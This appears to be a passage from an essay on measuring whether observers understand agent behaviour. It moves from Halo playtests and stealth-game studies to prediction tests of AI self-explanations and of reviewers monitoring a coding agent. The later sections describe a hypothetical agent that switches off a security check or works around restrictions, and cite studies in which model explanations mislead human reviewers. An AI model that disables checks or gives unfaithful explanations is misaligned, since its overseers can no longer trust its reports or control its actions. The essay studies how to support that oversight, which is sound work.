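Of the 17 notices, 14 (82 percent) were accurate. The agent left 3 of the 18 consequential calls (17 percent) unannounced and described 1 wrongly, so the owner had correct information about the other 14 (78 percent).

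The owner needs figures for both accuracy and omissions. An agent that posted a single accurate notice would score 100 percent for accuracy while leaving 17 calls unannounced. Posting notices for all 400 calls would leave nothing out, but nobody would read them. The owner should also look at each failure individually, because an unannounced change to the shipping code is much less serious than an unannounced email to every customer.

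A perfect result on one run would still prove little. If the agent failed to announce 15 percent of its consequential actions, and each omission were independent of the others, it would have about a 5 percent chance of announcing all 18. To be similarly confident that the omission rate is below 1 percent, the owner would need to check about 300 consequential actions without finding an omission. At 18 per run, that takes 17 runs.

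## Testing whether observers understand

An accurate announcement is no use if the player misses it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Developers can't easily judge this for themselves, so Bungie tested *Halo* on people who had never played it and weren't keen gamers. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, a page of speaker's notes from the studio's talk on the game, 25 to 35 of them played for an hour in a lab and then took a survey.

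The designers also watched people play. In one early test, more than half the players asked if they could stop and go home. The designers learned from the tests which animations players were misreading. Distance also affected how enemies came across. They looked oblivious when players sniped at them from far away, and robotic when the fighting stayed at close range. Bungie adjusted the weapons and the distance at which enemies became active to keep players between those ranges.

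The grunts show how obvious a cue may need to be. In early versions they ran away when an Elite died, but nobody noticed, so Bungie kept adding clues. By the time the game shipped, every grunt ran every time an Elite died, screaming and waving its hands above its head. Half the time, one of them also shouted, "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The speaker still estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection.

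That figure is a designer's guess, not a survey result. It seems to conflict with Isla's recollection that players noticed the grunts fleeing, but both could be right. A screaming alien with its arms in the air is hard to miss, but a player may think it's running from the gun. The difference affects play because only a player who has connected the panic with the Elite's death will shoot the Elite first to scatter the grunts.

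### Tougher enemies seem smarter

Bungie also asked playtesters how intelligent the enemies were. The slides by Butcher and Griesemer compare a test with weak enemies and a test with tough ones:

| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Difficulty about right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |

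The slides don't give the number of players, but the percentages fit 25 people in the first test (2 of 25 is 8 percent) and 28 in the second (12 of 28 is 43 percent), both within Bungie's usual range. If these inferred group sizes are right, chance alone would produce a split at least this unlikely about once in 200 times (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). The gap is probably real, but that doesn't mean players understood the tough enemies any better.

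Tough enemies live longer, so players who faced them saw more behavior that could seem intelligent. An enemy that dies within a second has time to fire a few shots, while one that survives for ten can also take cover, throw a grenade and retreat. Players facing tough enemies were also happier with the difficulty, and the speaker's notes say that players assume easy enemies are dumb. Any of this could raise the intelligence rating even if no player could say why an enemy did anything. And a player who understood the cowardly grunts perfectly might reasonably rate them "not intelligent".

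An experiment with characters from Ubisoft's military shooter *Ghost Recon Breakpoint* shows more directly that a character's readability can change with little effect on how intelligent it seems. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025), in *Breaking players' expectations*, showed 102 players four silent videos in which a soldier or a civilian either attacked or surrendered. Players expect soldiers to attack and civilians to surrender, so a character's clothes are a cue to what it will do. Whether the behavior matched the clothes accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in how predictable players found the character. It accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how intelligent they found it, so a designer who asked only about intelligence would have almost missed the effect.

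Even the predictability score was only a rating, and nobody had to predict anything.

### Four things to measure

A test of understanding can measure at least four things: whether people notice the cue, whether they can explain it, whether they can predict what comes next, and whether they act better because of it. For the grunts, the questions might look like this:

| Measure | Question or task | Successful result |
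|---|---|---|
| Noticing | "What happened after you killed the Elite?" | The player mentions that the grunts ran |
| Explaining | "Why did the grunts run?" | Because their leader had died |
| Predicting | Pause as another Elite falls and ask, "What will the grunts do next?" | Run away |
| Acting | Give the player a new group to fight with little ammunition | Players who had the cue shoot the Elite first more often than players who didn't |

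The first question to players has to be open-ended, because "Did you notice the grunts running away?" reveals that they ran, and most people will say yes. The person scoring players' explanations also shouldn't know which version of the game each player saw.

People can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A player who has seen grunts run five times may predict the sixth without knowing why they run. Probst and Bogon built a shooting game around this kind of unspoken knowledge, in which particular delays tended to come before particular events. A player who picked up the pattern could prepare for the next target without being able to state the rule. Conversely, the *F.E.A.R.* players who believed in reinforcements had the wrong explanation but still prepared sensibly for more enemies.

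Observers' confidence isn't a substitute for any of the four. Animating a robot to show forethought made people surer of their judgments about it but no more accurate, and many people trusted an agent's plan that always failed.

Measuring them separately also helps the designer decide what to fix. If players don't notice the grunts running, the run needs to be bigger or louder. If they notice but think the grunts are afraid of the gun, a bigger run won't help, but a line of dialogue that gives the reason might. If they can explain the panic but never use it, perhaps it's over too quickly to exploit.

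### How many people a prediction test needs

Suppose a designer wants to know whether players understand that a guard who lowers his lantern is about to give up the search. Sixty people each watch one short clip, which freezes before the guard does anything else. They then predict whether he will return to his post, search the cupboards or call for help. Thirty see him lower his lantern, and the other 30 see the same clip with the lantern held up throughout.

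*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a similar test with a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. People watched a 10-second clip, then picked the program's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". The last option is useful because people guessing among three answers will be right a third of the time on average.

Suppose 18 of the 30 people without the cue answer correctly (60 percent), compared with 24 of the 30 with it (80 percent). The difference is 20 points, with a standard error of

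√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3 to 43 points, so the lantern could help a lot or make no difference.

A larger test would narrow this down. The usual target is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it really exists. The approximate number of people needed is

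people per group ≈ 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 79

The designer needs about 80 people in each group, or 160 in total. If the cue raised the score only from 60 to 70 percent, each group would need about 350.

Bungie's playtests were still large enough for their purpose. If none of 30 players notices something, the share of all players who would notice it is very likely below 10 percent, and the designer can start fixing it. A test with 30 players can reveal a serious problem like this, but it can't show whether a revised animation is slightly better than the old one.

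Showing 30 people ten clips each would give the designer more information than showing them one each, but less than showing one clip each to 300 people, because somebody who misunderstands the lantern once will probably misunderstand it again.

A test of a spoken line should have a third group. Any line makes people look at the guard, so "I give up" might improve their predictions partly by drawing their attention. If the third group hears "My feet hurt" and predicts equally well, the meaning of "I give up" probably didn't help.

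### Controlled studies of barks and telegraphs

Few researchers have run controlled experiments on barks or telegraphs in games. *Investigating the Influence of Behaviors and Dialogs on Player Enjoyment in Stealth Games* (Al Enezi and Verbrugge, 2023) comes closest, and *Dynamic behaviors for stealth game characters* (Al Enezi, 2024) describes the same study more fully.

The 154 participants each played four rounds of up to 99 seconds, collecting coins on a map seen from above while avoiding four guards. In two of the rounds the guards' lines were vague, such as "I'll check this hall!", and in the other two they often named a room, as in "I need to clear out Storage!" The players also faced two kinds of search. In one, the guards worked out where the player could have gone since last being seen. In the other, the guards walked to random places for 82 of the players and always had the player's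 exact location for the other 72.

Having the guards name rooms made no significant difference to players' scores in either group, probably in part because players could see the whole map and watch where each guard went. Players facing guards who moved at random seemed to score slightly higher when the guards named rooms. Room names should help most there, because nothing else indicates where those guards are going.

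The results on enjoyment are mixed. Players who met the cheating guards strongly preferred the sensible searchers, whatever the guards said. In the other group, Al Enezi and Verbrugge report that naming rooms made the random guards as enjoyable as the sensible ones. But Al Enezi supports the effect of the wording with a chi-square value of 1.21 and a p-value of 0.01. With two options to choose between, a chi-square of 1.21 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.27, which is not significant. One of the numbers must be wrong, so the study should be repeated before anybody relies on this finding.

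When a guard picks Storage at random and shouts that he needs to clear it out, the line is accurate about where he's going but implies a reason he doesn't have. A player who believed him could predict his next move correctly and still be wrong about why he made it. Players weren't asked about either. The study measured scores and collected players' ratings of enjoyment, difficulty and how natural the guards seemed. It also didn't include silent guards, although players in a small preliminary study had preferred guards who spoke.

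In a second experiment, Poivet and colleagues tested how players act on a cue. Players completed two missions with orders to shoot only characters they were confident were enemies. In one group's missions, soldiers always attacked and civilians always surrendered. A second group saw the reverse, and in a third group's missions, both soldiers and civilians could attack or surrender. Players in the third group became less certain whether to shoot. Those in the second group learned to shoot at civilians and were more certain of their decisions than the third group, so players can learn even a strange cue if it's reliable.

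Players in the first group shot enemies from farther away, which suggests they decided sooner. But the differences between groups explained only about 1 percent of the variation in distance. Poivet and colleagues also believe that the group with dangerous civilians adapted over the two missions while the mixed group didn't, but their test of whether the groups changed differently was not significant.

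Neidert and Rohdell (2023) studied comprehension more directly in their master's thesis, *All at once or one by one*. They compared how well players understood cause and effect in a turn-based strategy game when its animations were played in different ways. None of these studies compared players' predictions of a character's next action with and without a bark or attack warning. The evidence for these techniques still comes mostly from what developers saw in their own playtests.

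### Do explanations help people predict a program?

Researchers who study explanations of computer programs have used prediction tests much more often. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups who watched a program play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw which parts of the screen the program focused on, one saw bars for the kinds of reward it expected, and one saw both explanations. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the group that saw neither. But with about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either explanation alone.

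*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a good way to separate tests of understanding from ratings of the explanations. People first predicted whether a program would go up or down and wrote a sentence giving their reason. They then rated how satisfying and trustworthy the explanations were. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people likewise predicted a *StarCraft II* program's next action and then explained its behavior in their own words.

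*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging a language model's explanation by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to new questions. The reader may also say that the explanation doesn't settle a question, so researchers can measure how widely an explanation applies separately from how often the predictions are right.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test, which has two phases. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. Then the predictor sees the explanation as well and predicts again. Any improvement should come from the explanation, but human predictors might also benefit a little from seeing the question twice, so it would be safer to use separate groups for the two phases.

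Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions asked for a judgment about a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the second profile differed in one or two details. Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement this represented:

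normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the lantern example, this would be (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because the cue corrects half of the mistakes. The models' explanations corrected 11 to 37 percent. They also helped more than explanations that another model wrote for the same answer. This suggests that a model can report something about its own decisions that an outsider can't work out.

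But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, although the principle it had given implied that it would stay on course.

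The predictors in that study were five other language models. People seem to gain much less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict yes-or-no answers from GPT-4, now an old model. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

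Hong and Roth count the 2 points as a modest improvement, but it amounts to only about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −3 to 7 points. The rise in confidence is much more striking, and it's worrying for anyone who plans to rely on human reviewers. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

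Language models did the same prediction task in another part of the study and gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Testing with model predictors is inexpensive and can cover thousands of questions, but it's a poor guide to what a person will understand.

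Explanations may also help least with unusual behavior and mistakes, when a supervisor needs them most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied these cases using open-ended requests, whereas Mayne and colleagues had used tidy profiles. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five models predict the Qwen models' behavior. After being trained to explain themselves, the Qwen models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse.

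### Pausing an agent's run

A prediction test for a software agent can work much like the one with the lantern. Suppose the online shop's agent is trying to install the new payment library on the test server, and a security check fails. The tester pauses a recording of the run there and asks reviewers what the agent will do next, why, and whether they would let it continue. Half the reviewers have seen only the tool calls and their results, while the other half have also read the agent's notices. Answers to the first question are easy to score because the log records what the agent did.

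The tester can also score the third answer if people who know the whole story have agreed beforehand on whether the agent should continue. The second is harder to score because the log doesn't contain the real reason. The tester can change possible reasons and rerun the agent, as with the 3 a.m. schedule, then check whether reviewers named one that changed what the agent did.

Reviewers should watch the agent work before they are asked to predict what it will do. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw three runs by a simple scripted agent and the start of a fourth, then predicted its next five steps. Asking for several steps also makes sense for a coding agent, because its next call may only read a file, while its fifth could switch off the security check.

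*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's output varies between runs, so a wrong prediction isn't always the fault of the reviewer or the notice. If the tester restarts the shop's agent 20 times from the pause, it might switch off the check in 12 runs and ask the owner in 8. Even a reviewer who understood the agent perfectly could then predict its action only 60 percent of the time. It would be fairer to ask reviewers how likely each action is and compare their answers with the 20 runs.

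Where the tester pauses matters even more. In the earlier example, 382 of the agent's 400 calls were routine. If the tester paused at random, a reviewer who always predicted another routine step would be right 95.5 percent of the time and would miss every consequential call. So the tester needs to place many of the pauses just before consequential calls and report those results separately.

An agent's worst actions may be too rare to collect, unlike the panic of Bungie's grunts, which happens every time an Elite dies. If an agent worked around a restriction once in 200 runs, the tester would need about 4,000 runs to get 20 examples. It is quicker to plant examples, as Anthropic did when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session. But a planted action may not resemble a real one, and reviewers who have spotted one will look harder for the next.

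Finding participants is also harder. Bungie could use almost anybody who hadn't played *Halo*, but reviewers of the shop's agent have to understand payment code, and hiring 160 of them would be expensive. Experts can also work out a lot from the tool calls alone. If they already predicted 90 percent of the agent's actions, a notice that corrected half of their mistakes would raise this to only 95 percent, and detecting that difference would require more than 400 experts in each group. In practice, a few experts would each have to judge many pauses, so the results would depend heavily on who those experts were.

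The agent may also change before the test is finished. Bungie could stop changing the grunts once enough players understood them, but a company that replaces the model behind its agent can't assume the old results still apply. GPT-6 Astra, for example, often wrote less reasoning than the model before it. Experience with one model can also give people the wrong expectations of another. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents replayed part of their own recorded sessions with three different agents, while a program imitated their writing style. On average, they ranked the smaller models higher than they had expected to, and 12 of the 16 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session.

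A company could have every new model carry out the same set of tasks, then pause each run at equivalent points. Replaying old recordings would take less work, but it would only test whether reviewers understood the old model.
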